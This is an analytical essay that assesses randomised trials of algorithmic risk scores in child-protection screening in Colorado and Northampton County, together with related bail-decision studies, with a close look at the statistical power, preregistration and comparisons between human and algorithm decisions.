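The most striking result is that, when the score was available, a child was 60 per cent less likely to be among the 1 per cent with the most harm on the index across both groups. But that 1 per cent is only about 47 of the 4,681 children. Given the sizes of the two groups, a 60 per cent fall means that roughly 31 of the 47 were in the control group, compared with about 21 if they had been evenly spread. Grimon and Mills did not register this outcome in advance, and a cut-off at 2 or 5 per cent would have been just as natural.

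The agency's own records show no detectable change. In the January 2025 draft, which already used all 4,681 children for these outcomes, 61 per cent of control children had a later referral, and the score lowered that by 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Placements rose by 0.3 points from a base of 3.5 per cent, with a standard error of 0.7. The trial could easily have missed a fall in placements of a third or a rise of nearly a half. It is also unclear whether a rise or a fall in placements would be better, since a team that finds more endangered children may cause more of them to be removed.

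A fall in hospital visits could also mean frightened parents stopped taking their children to hospital. Grimon and Mills checked visits for cancer and COVID-19, which maltreatment should hardly affect, and found no difference. Total hospital visits also barely changed. If families had been avoiding doctors, less urgent visits should have fallen first, but they did not.

### The same number of investigations, but different children

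At each level of risk, teams with the score screened in nearly the same share of children as teams without it. So the score did not help in the simplest way, by leading teams to investigate more children with high scores and fewer with low ones. In both groups, the share screened in rose only modestly with the score, because teams decide mostly on what the caller has just told them.

The teams must instead have chosen better among children with similar scores. Suppose that ten children with a score of 15 are referred in a month and the teams investigate three of them. When the teams can see the scores, they still investigate three, but they choose different children. A chart of investigation rates by score would look the same, although the children who most needed a visit might now be getting one.

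Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at the children whom teams screened out. Random assignment puts the groups with and without scores at equal risk at the start, and nobody investigated these children on their first referral. Less harm among screened-out children in the group with scores would therefore suggest that its teams chose safer children to screen out. In the January 2025 draft, the harm index for these children was 0.074 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (standard error 0.039). The inference is not certain, because teams can offer screened-out families voluntary help, and some of these families were investigated after a later referral. Grimon and Mills found no change in the overall amount of voluntary help.

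Among the children whom teams screened in, investigators found earlier injuries on 6 per cent of those in the control group, and the score raised that share by 5 percentage points (standard error 2). Investigators did not see the score, so it is unlikely to have made them search harder. These findings come from caseworkers' records rather than hospitals, so they are a useful check on the harm index. Two further tests gave similar results. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to investigate those with fewer recent hospital visits. Teams with the score showed no such tendency, even though they could not see medical records. The score also shifted investigations towards children with a higher statistical forecast of later harm.

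There is a difficulty with the size of the effect. If the score worked only by changing who was investigated, an average fall of 0.05 across all children means a fall of about 0.17 for each child investigated, since teams investigated 30 per cent. Many of those investigations would have happened anyway. If a third of them went to different children, each of these would have had to prevent about 0.5 standard deviations more harm than the investigation it replaced:

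0.05 / (0.30 × 1/3) = 0.5

That is more than the whole gap between children who entered foster care and the rest. An effect that large is hard to believe of a typical home visit, but easier to believe if a few visits each prevented a long series of emergencies. In the January 2025 draft, children in the worst 1 per cent had indices from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. The 60 per cent fall in the newer version amounts to about 23 fewer such children in the group with scores. If each would otherwise have been 5 standard deviations worse off, they would account for an average effect of 0.045, which is nearly all of the effect found. So the mechanism is plausible, but the trial's main result may depend on about two dozen children.

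### Why would a summary of old records help?

Teams could already look up almost everything behind the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that it made their reading of a family less noisy, and they set this out in a small model. A child has a true risk r, which the team cannot see. It sees a signal m, which equals r plus a random error e, and combines it with the average risk α of children like this one:

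estimate = (1 − γ)α + γm

γ = Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e))

Here Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and γ is the reliability of the signal. Suppose that average risk is 10, the signal for Daniel is 20, and true risk and error have the same variance. Then γ is 1/2 and the team's estimate is 15. If the score halves the variance of the error, γ rises to 2/3 and the estimate to about 16.7, because the team gives more weight to the signal about Daniel and less to the average risk.

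The model assumes that the score reduces error, so it cannot be used as evidence that the score does. The teams' notes provide some direct evidence. When the score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings, several children or custody (p = 0.059), and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills interpret this as teams paying more attention to the whole household and to how its present situation differs from its past. In one meeting, the note-keeper recorded scores of 8, 2 and 1 and added that the family had used resources such as a crisis centre. The team closed the referral and offered voluntary services.

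This is the weakest part of the explanation. Grimon and Mills first searched the notes for differences without choosing words in advance and found no pattern. They then built the word groups from their theory of how the tool might work. A team that writes "high score because of past referrals" would also count as paying attention to time, even if it was only giving a reason to discount the score, as teams did in Douglas County.

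The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals. About half the children had notes with a question mark or a word such as "unclear". The January 2025 draft shows that the harm index fell by about 0.14 for these children and did not fall for the rest. The pattern was similar for discussions of at least 15 minutes and for children with a recent hospital visit. This fits the idea that a summary helps most when a team has a lot to sort through. The hospital-visit result has another possible explanation, which is that children with no recent visits had few future visits to prevent. In Douglas County, teams mostly kept to their decisions when a score conflicted with them, but a team could change how it weighs a difficult family without anyone saying they had changed their mind.

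### Black children with low scores

Without the score, Black children were much more likely to be investigated than other children at similar predicted risk. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 60 percentage points, but it nearly disappeared when the score was available. Across all scores, the tool cut investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points and roughly halved the gap with other children, although the change in the gap was not statistically significant.

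In the model, this happens if teams overestimate the average risk α for Black children, because a clearer signal makes them rely less on that average. Grimon and Mills add, from their conversations with staff, that a low score may have made caseworkers confident enough to close a referral they would otherwise have investigated to be safe. If so, the score corrected a bias that many critics expected it to worsen.

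But the trial included only 170 Black children, and dividing them by trial group and by high or low score leaves just 23 in the smallest of the four cells. At the trial's average of 2.24 children per referral, that is about ten families. Siblings normally share one decision, so a different decision about one family would move the rate by around 10 points. If teams investigated about 30 per cent of other low-scoring children, a 60-point gap in the control group means they investigated about 90 per cent of low-scoring Black children. Even if caseworkers are biased, it is hard to believe that they regularly investigate that many. Some of the gap was probably due to chance in a very small control group, and that part would have disappeared in the other group even without a score.

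Race was also missing for 29 per cent of the children. Grimon and Mills counted them as not Black in the main comparison, then tried alternatives, including counting them all as Black and adding race from hospital records. The result kept the same direction, but its size and precision varied. These checks don't solve the problem of having few Black families in the trial. The finding justifies repeating the test in a county with a larger Black population, but it is too weak to support a promise that a score will reduce racial disparities.

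The evidence that fewer investigations did not harm these children is even weaker. Their average harm index was similar with and without the score, but the trial could not have ruled out a substantial increase in harm.

### What the researchers planned, and what they reported

Researchers who measure many outcomes can usually find a few that look significant. Registering a plan in advance limits this. Grimon and Mills published their plan in August 2020 on the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials. They planned four arms: no tool, a score with an explanation of what raised or lowered it, a score alone, and an explanation alone. The county asked them to keep only two, score or no score. They had also hoped to study truancy and test scores but could not get school records.

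The original plan mentioned hospital visits only in general terms, alongside dozens of measures such as re-referral and removal within 1, 2, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. On 22 September 2022, six months after the trial ended, the researchers added a detailed list of hospital outcomes to the AEA RCT Registry entry. They had seen the codebooks for the hospital records but, according to the entry, were still preparing to receive the records. All six components of the harm index have some basis in that list, so the researchers did not choose them after seeing which ones had changed. But they decided what to average, and how, after adding the list, which does not mention an index and includes preventive care, medical costs and other measures that the index leaves out.

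The reported results have also changed:

| | January 2025 draft | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the main hospital analysis | 3,431, referred in the first year | All 4,681 |
| Kinds of visit in the harm index | 5 | 6, adding substance exposure |
| Change in harm index | −0.061 (p about 0.04) | −0.05 (p = 0.046) |
| Change in injury admissions | −29% (p about 0.01) | −21% (p = 0.068) |
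| Change in chance of being in the worst 1% | About −67% | −60% |

The effects seem to be smaller mainly because the sample is larger. The January 2025 draft already included a check on all 4,681 children, which showed a fall of 0.049, almost the same as the new main estimate. There was a case for using only the first year, because children referred late dilute any effect. Those referred in March 2022 had only about three months of hospital records, and after the trial ended the tool showed scores for control families too. But the registered plan did not mention this restriction, and it did list substance exposure. The newer version follows the plan more closely on both points, so its smaller numbers are preferable. Grimon and Mills still reported the older 29 per cent fall in a revision that appears to date from August 2025.

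Two other findings disappeared. The January 2025 draft tested whether the score narrowed gaps in harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families. The p-values for the four gaps ranged from 0.145 to 0.552. A joint test of all four gave a p-value below 0.001, but that result came from a software error. The point estimates still suggest larger benefits for disadvantaged children, and the newer version's abstract still reports them, but the evidence is now weak.

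The other concerned high scorers. Halfway through the trial, Grimon and Mills reported in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* that staff already responded to risk and that the score seemed to improve their targeting further. But in a later draft, they reported that teams with the score had become slightly less likely to investigate high scorers and more likely to investigate low ones (p = 0.098). They then discovered that 544 of the children had gone to an overflow group that never opened the tool, and the pattern disappeared when they excluded those children.

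Excluding them was right, because a score that nobody looked at cannot have changed a decision. But the episode is a reason for caution about the rest of the paper. Chance differences among children whose teams never saw a score had helped produce a draft's headline result, and the p-value for that result was not much higher than the 0.068 now reported for injuries.

### How much weight can p = 0.046 bear?

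Grimon and Mills give the trial's power as 0.85. Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. The figure is too high if the true effect equals their estimate. An effect of 0.05 is 2 standard errors from zero, and a two-sided test at the 10 per cent level requires an estimate at least 1.645 standard errors away. Estimates from repeated trials would scatter around 2 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the share that pass is

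Φ(2 − 1.645) = Φ(0.355) ≈ 0.64

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At the stricter 5 per cent level the power is only about 0.52. Even a one-sided test at the 10 per cent level, which looks only for a reduction in harm, would have a power of 0.76. To reach 0.85 with the two-sided test, the true effect would have to be about 0.067, a third larger than the estimate.

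Low power makes the estimate likely to be too large, though the effect may still be real. If the true reduction were 0.03, a trial with this standard error would find a significant reduction about a third of the time. Those significant estimates, which are the ones people hear about, would average nearly 0.06, or nearly twice the true reduction.

Grimon and Mills offer fairly good evidence that their result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of index. In the January 2025 draft they built the index in several other ways, and the estimate stayed close to the original. Weights designed to detect an effect common to all the outcomes gave a fall of 0.054. Leaving out the first 60 days after the referral instead of 30 gave 0.067, and including every day gave 0.051. They also reshuffled the children's assignments at random many times to see how often chance alone would match the result, and got a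 p-value of 0.04. The least favourable version recorded only whether a child had any visit of each kind, rather than how many. It gave a fall of 0.056, but with a standard error of 0.037 this was not statistically significant, as one would expect if much of the effect comes from a few children with many visits.

Children who had been to hospital before the trial were about 4 percentage points less likely to be assigned to the score group, which could by itself produce fewer visits in that group afterwards. But the two groups had nearly equal harm indices in the six months before their first referral, and adjusting for all the recorded differences reduced the January estimate only from 0.061 to 0.056. When the researchers made the extreme assumption that the children who switched groups had no harmful visits at all, the estimated fall shrank to 0.047 and was no longer statistically significant.

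These checks show that the result does not depend on one arbitrary choice, but they cannot rule out chance, because every version of the analysis uses the same children. If luck put too many badly harmed children in the control group, it would affect every version. The injuries that investigators found are more helpful here because they come from a different set of records. On all this evidence, the score more likely than not reduced harm, probably by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

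### What the tool cost

The tool could justify its expense even if its benefit were much smaller than estimated. It cost $250,000 to develop and $15,000 a year to maintain, or $280,000 over two years. In the January 2025 draft, Grimon and Mills treated the drop in the worst 1 per cent as 20 children spared from maltreatment. They valued the benefit at $250,000 per child, a low estimate of the lifetime cost of maltreatment. About a quarter of that cost falls on the government, so the total benefit of $5 million includes $1.25 million in public savings.

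The estimate of 20 children protected is generous, because it comes from the outcome that was not preregistered, and a child with many hospital visits has not necessarily been maltreated. But at the same values, the tool would pay for itself by protecting two children, or five if only the government's savings count. The teams did not carry out more investigations and spent about as long on each decision, so there was little other cost.

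## Would the score alone have done better?

Children whose teams had the score came to slightly less harm, but we can't tell from this whether the score alone would have done better, as in the invented County A, or worse, as in County B. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone. They conclude that staff and score together "would outperform algorithmic automation in efficiency and equity". Their evidence on equity, meaning who gets investigated, is better than their evidence on harm.

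### A rule no county could adopt

The trial did not test decisions based on the score alone, because making them that way would be illegal. The agency must by law investigate some low-scoring referrals, and it needs evidence beyond the score to investigate a high-scoring one. At one meeting, the team noted that there was no allegation of abuse or neglect, and that there were custody issues between parents who had separated three weeks earlier. The team closed the referral, and a high score could not lawfully have changed that decision.

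The algorithm-only rule that Grimon and Mills studied ignores these laws. A lawful version would investigate the compulsory referrals first, set aside the ineligible ones and rank only the rest by score. It might well do better, because it would catch serious first allegations that the score leaves out, but it would also need people to read and sort each allegation. Grimon and Mills did not estimate results for such a mixed rule, so even if teams clearly did better than the score alone, that would not prove they should keep full discretion.

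### Four groups of children

The first estimate uses the control group, whose scores the computer had calculated but not shown to the teams. Grimon and Mills ranked these children by score and simulated screening in the top 30 per cent, the same share the teams had investigated. Children scoring 16 or more made up about 28 per cent of the trial, so Daniel's 15 would put him at the cut-off.

Comparing the paper decision with the team's real one sorts the children into four groups. Where the two decisions agree, the child's hospital records already show what the algorithm-only rule would have produced. Where they disagree, Grimon and Mills had to make assumptions. If staff screened a child in and the rule would not have, they assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. If staff screened a child out and the rule would have screened the child in, they estimate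 the child's harm as

max(yᵢ − R, H)

Here yᵢ is the harm index that child i actually had after being screened out, and R is the amount by which an investigation is assumed to lower it. H is the lowest possible index, that of a child with no hospital visits of the six kinds. The formula takes the larger of the two values so that an investigation cannot leave a child with fewer than zero visits. Nobody knows R, so Grimon and Mills repeated the calculation for a range of values of R.

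Here is an invented example with ten children, in which H is −0.25 and R is 0.5:

| Staff's decision | Score's decision | Children | Real harm index | Harm index under the algorithm-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | In | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 (observed) |
| In | Out | 2 | −0.25 and 0.35 | −0.25 and 0.35 (assumed unchanged) |
| Out | In | 2 | 0.95 and −0.05 | 0.45 and −0.25 (from the formula) |
| Out | Out | 5 | −0.25 each | −0.25 each (observed) |
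| Average | | 10 | 0 | −0.07 |

The child at 0.95 improves by the full 0.5, but the child at −0.05 improves by only 0.2 before reaching the floor. Together, these improvements lower the average for all ten children by 0.07.

Meanwhile, the two children whom only the staff screened in lose their investigations but are no worse off. If those investigations had also prevented 0.5 standard deviations of harm each, the two children would have ended up at 0.25 and 0.85 without them. The average under the algorithm-only rule would then be 0.03, slightly worse than the staff's average. Whether the score looks better or worse than staff in this example therefore depends on the assumption in the second row.

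### A generous bound and a blunt test

Since the rule gains from its new investigations and loses nothing from the ones it drops, the estimate cannot be worse than the result for staff alone. For any given R, it is the best the score alone could have done. Grimon and Mills compared this best case with the results of teams that had the score. If R is below 1 standard deviation, which they consider realistic, children whose teams had the score came to less harm than in the best case for the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. If R is larger, the amount of harm is about equal.

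It seems impressive that staff with the score at least matched a rule that received so much benefit of the doubt. But the comparison could hardly have come out otherwise. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the teams with the score runs from a fall in harm of 0.01 to a fall of 0.09. In the control group, the teams' decisions had little to do with the score. If they had been entirely unrelated, the children whom staff screened out and the rule would screen in would make up 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent, of the group. With R at 0.5, the rule could then lower average harm by at most

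0.21 × 0.5 ≈ 0.105

and in practice by less, because many of these children had little or no harm to prevent. Almost any result the rule could plausibly have produced would fall inside the interval.

Grimon and Mills also ran the calculation for an "oracle", a rule with perfect foresight that screens in the 30 per cent of children who later came to the most harm. Even the oracle outperformed staff with the score only if R was above 0.5. Caseworkers cannot really come close to perfect foresight, so this result reflects the test's weakness more than their skill. If the test can barely distinguish them from an oracle, it has little chance of showing whether a real score alone does better or worse than they do.

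The bound is also less generous to the algorithm-only rule than it looks. It gives every investigation the same effect R, but the trial's measured benefit may have come from about two dozen children who each avoided a long series of emergencies. If a visit can do that for a child, R for that child is perhaps 5, far above the range Grimon and Mills call realistic. The comparison counts these rare successes for staff with the score, but counts them for the algorithm-only rule only at the far end of the chart, where the two do about equally well.

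### Relying on the score a little more

A county that cannot leave decisions to the score could still rely on it in part, for instance by investigating every child above a certain score unless a supervisor objects. This rule would help if the high-scoring children whom teams screen out later come to a lot of harm, because it would catch cases that the teams miss.

Grimon and Mills therefore looked at what happened to screened-out children at each score. Among those who scored 20, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's mean when teams did not have the score, but only 0.1 above when they did. They conclude that a default would have helped teams without the score a lot, but that teams who could see it had already achieved most of the gain.

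This test is sensible because it measures only how much harm is left to prevent, which requires no assumption about R. But it relies on data from few children. If the five highest scores were equally common, roughly 80 screened-out children in the control group and 100 in the other group had a score of 20. The most harmed child in the trial had an index of 29, and one such child among 80 would raise the average by about 0.36. The difference between the two groups is 0.46, with a p-value of 0.070.

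If the county has staff for only a fixed number of investigations, each child the default adds displaces one the team would have chosen, and nobody knows how much harm a visit to the displaced child would have prevented. Grimon and Mills do not settle this, because they compare the screened-out 20s with the average referred child rather than with the children who would be displaced.

The result fits what caseworkers say about high scores. About 30 per cent of the children with the highest scores had been through an investigation in the year before their referral, and many high scorers already had an open case. Some of the children who scored 20 and were screened out may have come to little harm because a caseworker was already visiting. A default to investigate high scores would have sent another investigator to these families, probably for little benefit.

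### Who would have been investigated

For the third estimate, Grimon and Mills worked out which children the algorithm-only rule would have picked. They had every control child's score, so they could count those in the top 30 per cent without assuming anything about what an investigation achieves.

The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families than staff did on their own. Low-income here means the family received food stamps, as nearly two-thirds of the children's families did. Grimon and Mills compared Black children with others, Hispanic children with others, girls with boys, and low-income children with the rest. In all four comparisons, teams that had the score came closer to equal rates than the algorithm-only rule did. Some of these differences are imprecise. The comparison for Black children again depends on only 170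 of them, and the county had no record of ethnicity for a third of the sample.

It is hard to tell from the counts whether the extra investigations would have been unfair, because the groups did not face equal danger. Without the score, Hispanic children had a harm index 0.18 higher than other children, and low-income children 0.11 higher. Staff nevertheless investigated Hispanic children at about the same rate as other children with similar scores. They may have been correcting for a history inflated by past surveillance, or they may have been missing Hispanic children who needed help. Whether the equal rates seem worrying or welcome depends on whether one thinks investigations mostly protect children or mostly burden families.

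Grimon and Mills try to settle this by calculating the harm bound again for each group. They find that the additional investigations of Hispanic and low-income children would not have reduced harm by more than staff with the score already did, and suggest that these investigations may not have been warranted. But the group results depend on the same assumptions about R and also have wide confidence intervals, now with fewer children, so they are weaker evidence than the count of who would be investigated.

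The trial gives moderate evidence that staff with the score did better than staff without it. It doesn't establish whether they did better on harm than the score alone would have, because the confidence intervals include better, equal and worse results. The paper's claim of complementarity, that the combination outperformed either alone, is therefore too strong on harm. Staff with the score probably spread investigations more evenly than the score alone would have, which gives readers who value this for its own sake a reason to keep people in charge.

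### Bounds that assume less

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar approach in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They use a narrower standard, judging each decision by what would have happened without any intervention. By this standard, a child protection team would be wrong to screen out a child who then came to harm (a miss) or to investigate a child who would have been safe anyway (a needless investigation).

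Researchers can count misses, because they see what happens to screened-out children. They cannot count needless investigations, but in a randomised trial they can still tell whether the score reduced them. Suppose 80 in every 100 referred children would be safe without an investigation. Random assignment makes this number the same, on average, in both groups. If teams without the score screen out 58 of the safe children and teams with it screen out 61, needless investigations must have fallen from 22 to 19. The fall would be 3 whatever the total number of safe children, so researchers do not need to know that total.

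For the score alone, the difficulty is confined to children whom staff investigated and the rule would not have. Nobody sees how these children would have fared without a visit. Grimon and Mills assume they would have been no worse off. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate both extremes, first supposing that all of them would have come to harm and then that none would. Each such child counts as an error for the rule in the first case and for the staff in the second. If both kinds of error matter equally, the gap between the two error rates is therefore uncertain by up to

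2 × (share of children whom staff screened in and the rule would screen out)

A second trial group narrows this range somewhat.

They applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without payment or to set cash bail. In a randomly chosen set of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. The judge set cash bail against a recommendation to release in only 7 to 9 per cent of cases, so the range was at most 19 percentage points wide. In the Colorado trial the corresponding share would be around 21 per cent, and the range about 42 points wide. The Colorado data therefore probably cannot show whether staff or the score alone would lead to less harm.

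In Dane County the range was narrow enough to be useful. Seeing the score did not detectably improve the judge's decisions, and the score alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. In the published version, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge was preferable if a needless bail order counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who was then arrested again. At lower ratios, the data did not favour either. These are interim results from 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those enrolled. The researchers also tested Llama 3, an openly available language model, and found it harsher than the judge. But they gave it only the inputs to the risk score, so this is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file.

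The two methods rest on different assumptions. Grimon and Mills need a value for R and must assume that the investigations dropped by the rule had done no good, but they can then estimate actual harm to children. Ben-Michael and colleagues need neither, but they must assume that the score affects outcomes only through the yes-or-no decision. This is plausible in Dane County, provided that the judge did not tell defendants about the score. It is doubtful in Colorado, because a team can still offer voluntary help to a family it screens out, and the score might have improved the choice of whom to help. Their method also treats an investigation as correct whenever the child would otherwise have come to harm, even if the investigation could not have prevented it.

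### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

The families at highest risk are not always the ones a visit helps most. Suppose a visit would lower the chance of serious injury from 40 to 38 per cent in one family, perhaps because a caseworker already comes every week, and from 15 to 5 per cent in another. A risk score ranks the first family higher, but 100 visits would prevent about 2 injuries among families like the first and 10 among families like the second.

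Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, make this point about bail and divide people by what would happen under each decision. The same division applies to child protection. Some children would be safe with or without an investigation, and some would come to harm either way. An investigation would protect a third group and harm a fourth, for example by driving a frightened mother away from a relative who had been helping her. A risk score cannot separate the third group, the only one that benefits from an investigation, from the children who would come to harm either way, because both are at high risk if nobody intervenes. The Colorado score is even less suited to finding them, since it predicts placement, which usually happens only after the agency has intervened.

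This may explain how teams with the score could reduce harm without investigating more high scorers. Grimon and Mills suggest that caseworkers were judging, at least in part, how much a visit would help, though the trial did not measure this directly. The algorithm-only rule in their estimates is a weak comparison because it ranks children by something other than the agency's real aim and does not take the new allegation into account.

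Other algorithms might compete better with staff than the county's score. One could rank children by predicted benefit, another could use the text of the allegation, and a third could predict hospital visits instead of placement. Grimon and Mills built a forecast of hospital visits from family history, past hospital visits and details of the referral, but they used it to check which children the teams had chosen and don't report how it would have performed alone. They calculated the harm bound only for the county's score and the oracle. The oracle's results leave open the possibility that a better algorithm could beat staff if investigations are effective enough.

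Predicting benefit is the hardest of these, because no child is both investigated and left alone. Researchers would have to compare investigated children with screened-out children who were similar in everything that influenced the decision and also affects harm. Imai and colleagues can defend this assumption for bail decisions in four Utah counties, because judges there decide from paper files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officer's account of the arrest. Even so, they propose a way to evaluate decisions by their benefit, not a score that predicts it. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills had only broad categories for the allegations and the teams' uneven notes, not the text of the calls. If teams investigated because callers sounded alarmed, and those children were already in more danger, a model trained on these records could wrongly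 predict that investigations cause harm.

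## Northampton County, Pennsylvania: a score for supervisors

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Unlike in the larger Colorado trial, the score had a detectable effect on how many children entered foster care. More of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for lower-risk children. There were fewer later referrals, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Whether the children were better off depends on why the referrals fell and on how foster care affects children who would otherwise have stayed at home.

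### What the supervisors saw

In March 2021 the county hired the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the group behind the Allegheny and Douglas tools. The centre planned to deliver a prototype within a year and then spend two years validating it and training staff (CSDA, 2021). The county later showed the software to a council committee, as LehighValleyNews.com describes in *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*. The tool predicts placement within one year, not two, and shows a score from 1 to 20 on a dial with five coloured sections. The county's director of human services, Sue Wandalowski, told the committee that the chance of placement was about 1 per cent for children at "very low" risk and 38 per cent for those at "very high" risk. The model uses previous removals, past referrals and parents' mental health, but not race or criminal history.

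At that time, supervisors used the score only to check reports that screeners wanted to close. A screener judged each report without a score. If the screener decided against an investigation, the supervisor ran the tool and could close the report without reading the file if the score was 8 or lower. Baron and colleagues describe a broader task, deciding "which cases need closer scrutiny", and their title refers to investigations. Checking reports before they are closed can lead to investigations that would not otherwise have happened, while a score seen during an investigation can influence the decision to remove a child. It is unclear from the paper's abstract which of these uses the trial tested.

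The abstract also omits effect sizes, standard errors, how often supervisors looked at the score, how long the researchers followed the children, and whether they randomized referrals, families or supervisors. Randomizing referrals could have let families who were referred again move between groups, as they did in Douglas County, while randomizing supervisors would have left few to compare in a county this size. Baron lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, so the estimates may still change.

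The size of the trial gives some idea of how large the effect on placements must have been. Suppose that half the referrals had the score available and that a fifth of each half were at very high risk, or about 475 referrals. If 38 per cent of those children would enter foster care anyway, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(0.38 × 0.62 × (1/475 + 1/475)) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. A rise would therefore have to reach about 6 points, from 38 to 44 per cent, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Siblings tend to enter care together, which pushes the requirement higher. Either the score had a large effect on these children, or the evidence for an effect is weak.

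By the same arithmetic, a trial of this size can establish little about race. If a quarter of the children were Black and 5 per cent of all children entered foster care, the standard error for a change in the gap between Black and other children would be about 1.5 percentage points. Even an estimate of zero would then be compatible with the score having widened the gap by nearly 3 points, more than half the average placement rate. With fewer Black children, the uncertainty would be greater. The result is therefore reassuring only about very large changes. It also depends on how the researchers measured disparities. If Black children more often have high scores, a tool that leads to more placements of high scorers will widen the overall gap, even if supervisors treat children with the same score alike.

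### Why later referrals might fall

Removing a child can stop referrals without improving anything at home. If Daniel and his sister had moved to a foster home, their mother could not have left them alone at night, and his teacher would have had no new reason to call the hotline. The children would have been safer while they were away, but that safety might have ended when they went home.

Services can also reduce hotline calls without reducing harm. Once a family has a caseworker, a worried teacher may call the caseworker instead of the hotline. But services also add caseworkers and foster parents who may report concerns themselves, so the measured fall in calls could understate the improvement.

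Comparing the fall in re-referrals with the rise in placements can help narrow down the explanations. Leaving aside any effect on siblings who stay at home, each extra placement can directly prevent at most one child from being re-referred. If placements rose by 6 percentage points among the fifth of children at highest risk, that is 1.2 points across all children, so removal could directly lower the share of children re-referred by at most 1.2 points. But if 61 per cent of children would otherwise have had a later referral, as in the Colorado control group, the fall would have to be about 2.8 points to be statistically significant in a trial this size. A significant fall across all children would therefore suggest that something besides removal contributed, perhaps the extra services.

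This argument fails if the fall was mainly among high-risk children, because the rise in placements among them could be as large as the fall. It also fails if Baron and colleagues counted referrals rather than children, since removing one child can prevent several calls. The abstract gives only the direction of the change, so removal could still explain the whole change.

A better test would compare all the children in both groups and follow them until most of those placed had returned home. Comparing only the children who stayed at home could mislead. If supervisors with the score removed more of the children in greatest danger, the children left at home in that group would be safer on average, even if the score had helped none of them. Hospital records would also help, as they did in Colorado, although foster parents may take a child to the doctor more readily than the child's own parents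 did.

Los Angeles County also gives scores to supervisors. According to an undated flyer from Safe and Stable Futures, a group that campaigns for these tools, the county's pilot brought more consultation on cases and fewer repeat reports, with no increase in placements. That would be a better result for families than Northampton's, but the flyer gives no figures for the pilot and does not explain how the comparison was made.

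### A prediction that helps to make itself true

Northampton's score predicts placement, and supervisors placed more of the high-scoring children when they saw the score. This makes the predictions self-fulfilling, so anyone who later checks them against those placements will overestimate the tool's accuracy.

A score that contains no information can still appear to predict foster care if supervisors act on it. Suppose a computer gives 100 of 1,000 referred children a high score at random, and 5 per cent of the children would enter foster care whatever their score. Supervisors who trust the score have five more of the 100 high scorers removed. An auditor who looks at the records a year later will find that 10 per cent of the high scorers entered care, compared with 5 per cent of the others, and may conclude that the tool works.

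A real score does contain information, so only part of its apparent accuracy is false. If p is the placement rate among high scorers when nobody sees the score, and d is the change caused by showing it, the auditor observes

p + d

but needs p to judge the prediction. With the figures used above, the auditor would see 44 per cent instead of 38. The error can also go the other way. If a high score brings a family help that keeps the child at home, d is negative and an accurate score looks inaccurate. Northampton's supervisors gave high-risk children both more services and more placements, and the net effect was more placements.

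During a randomised trial, researchers can estimate p from the control group. Once every supervisor has the score, there is no control group. If the county refits the model to its newer records, the new model will be based partly on placements that the old scores caused. The county could prevent this by keeping the score hidden for a small random share of referrals. It could also check the scores against injuries treated in hospital, which supervisors do not decide, although a high score can affect these injuries too if it leads to help for the family.

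Agencies can also limit who sees the score. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, its investigators and caseworkers do not see the score once staff have decided to investigate. The score therefore cannot directly influence a decision to remove a child, but it can have an indirect effect, because a child is more likely to be removed if staff investigate the referral than if they close it.

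The trial's own comparison does not have this problem, because the timing of supervisors' access to the score was random. But the rise in placements means only that supervisors moved closer to what a model of past placements predicted, which is not in itself evidence of better targeting. For evidence that supervisors chose the right children, Baron and colleagues have to rely on the fall in later referrals and on whatever is known about the effects of placement.

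### Does placement help?

Adults who grew up in foster care had incomes 33 per cent below the national median, according to surveys cited by Kroeger, Monahan and Perry in *How Can Research Improve Foster Care Policy and Practice*. But most of them had faced hardship before entering care, so the gap does not measure the effect of foster care itself.

Gross and Baron (2021), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, found a better comparison in Michigan. (Baron is also an author of the Northampton trial.) Michigan's local offices assign most investigations by rotation, and some investigators recommend removal more readily than others. Within the same area and year, it is therefore close to chance whether a family gets a strict investigator or a lenient one. Researchers can use this to estimate the effect of placement:

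effect = difference in later outcomes / difference in placement rates

For example, if strict investigators place 3 per cent of children and lenient ones place 1 per cent, and the share of children with a later allegation is 0.264 percentage points lower under the strict investigators, then placement is estimated to reduce the chance of a later allegation by 0.264 / 0.02, or 13.2 percentage points. The calculation assumes that strict investigators affect children only through placement and the services that come with it. That is somewhat doubtful, because the same investigator also decides whether the evidence supports the allegation, and that decision can bring a family services without a removal.

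Gross and Baron estimated the 13.2-point figure from more than 200,000 investigations of school-age children between 2008 and 2016. Placement roughly halved the chance of a later allegation, from 25.5 per cent. It also raised school attendance by 6 per cent and mathematics scores by 0.36 standard deviations, a large gain. Juvenile delinquency seemed to fall too, but that estimate was less precise. The school results are especially useful because they do not depend on who reports a family.

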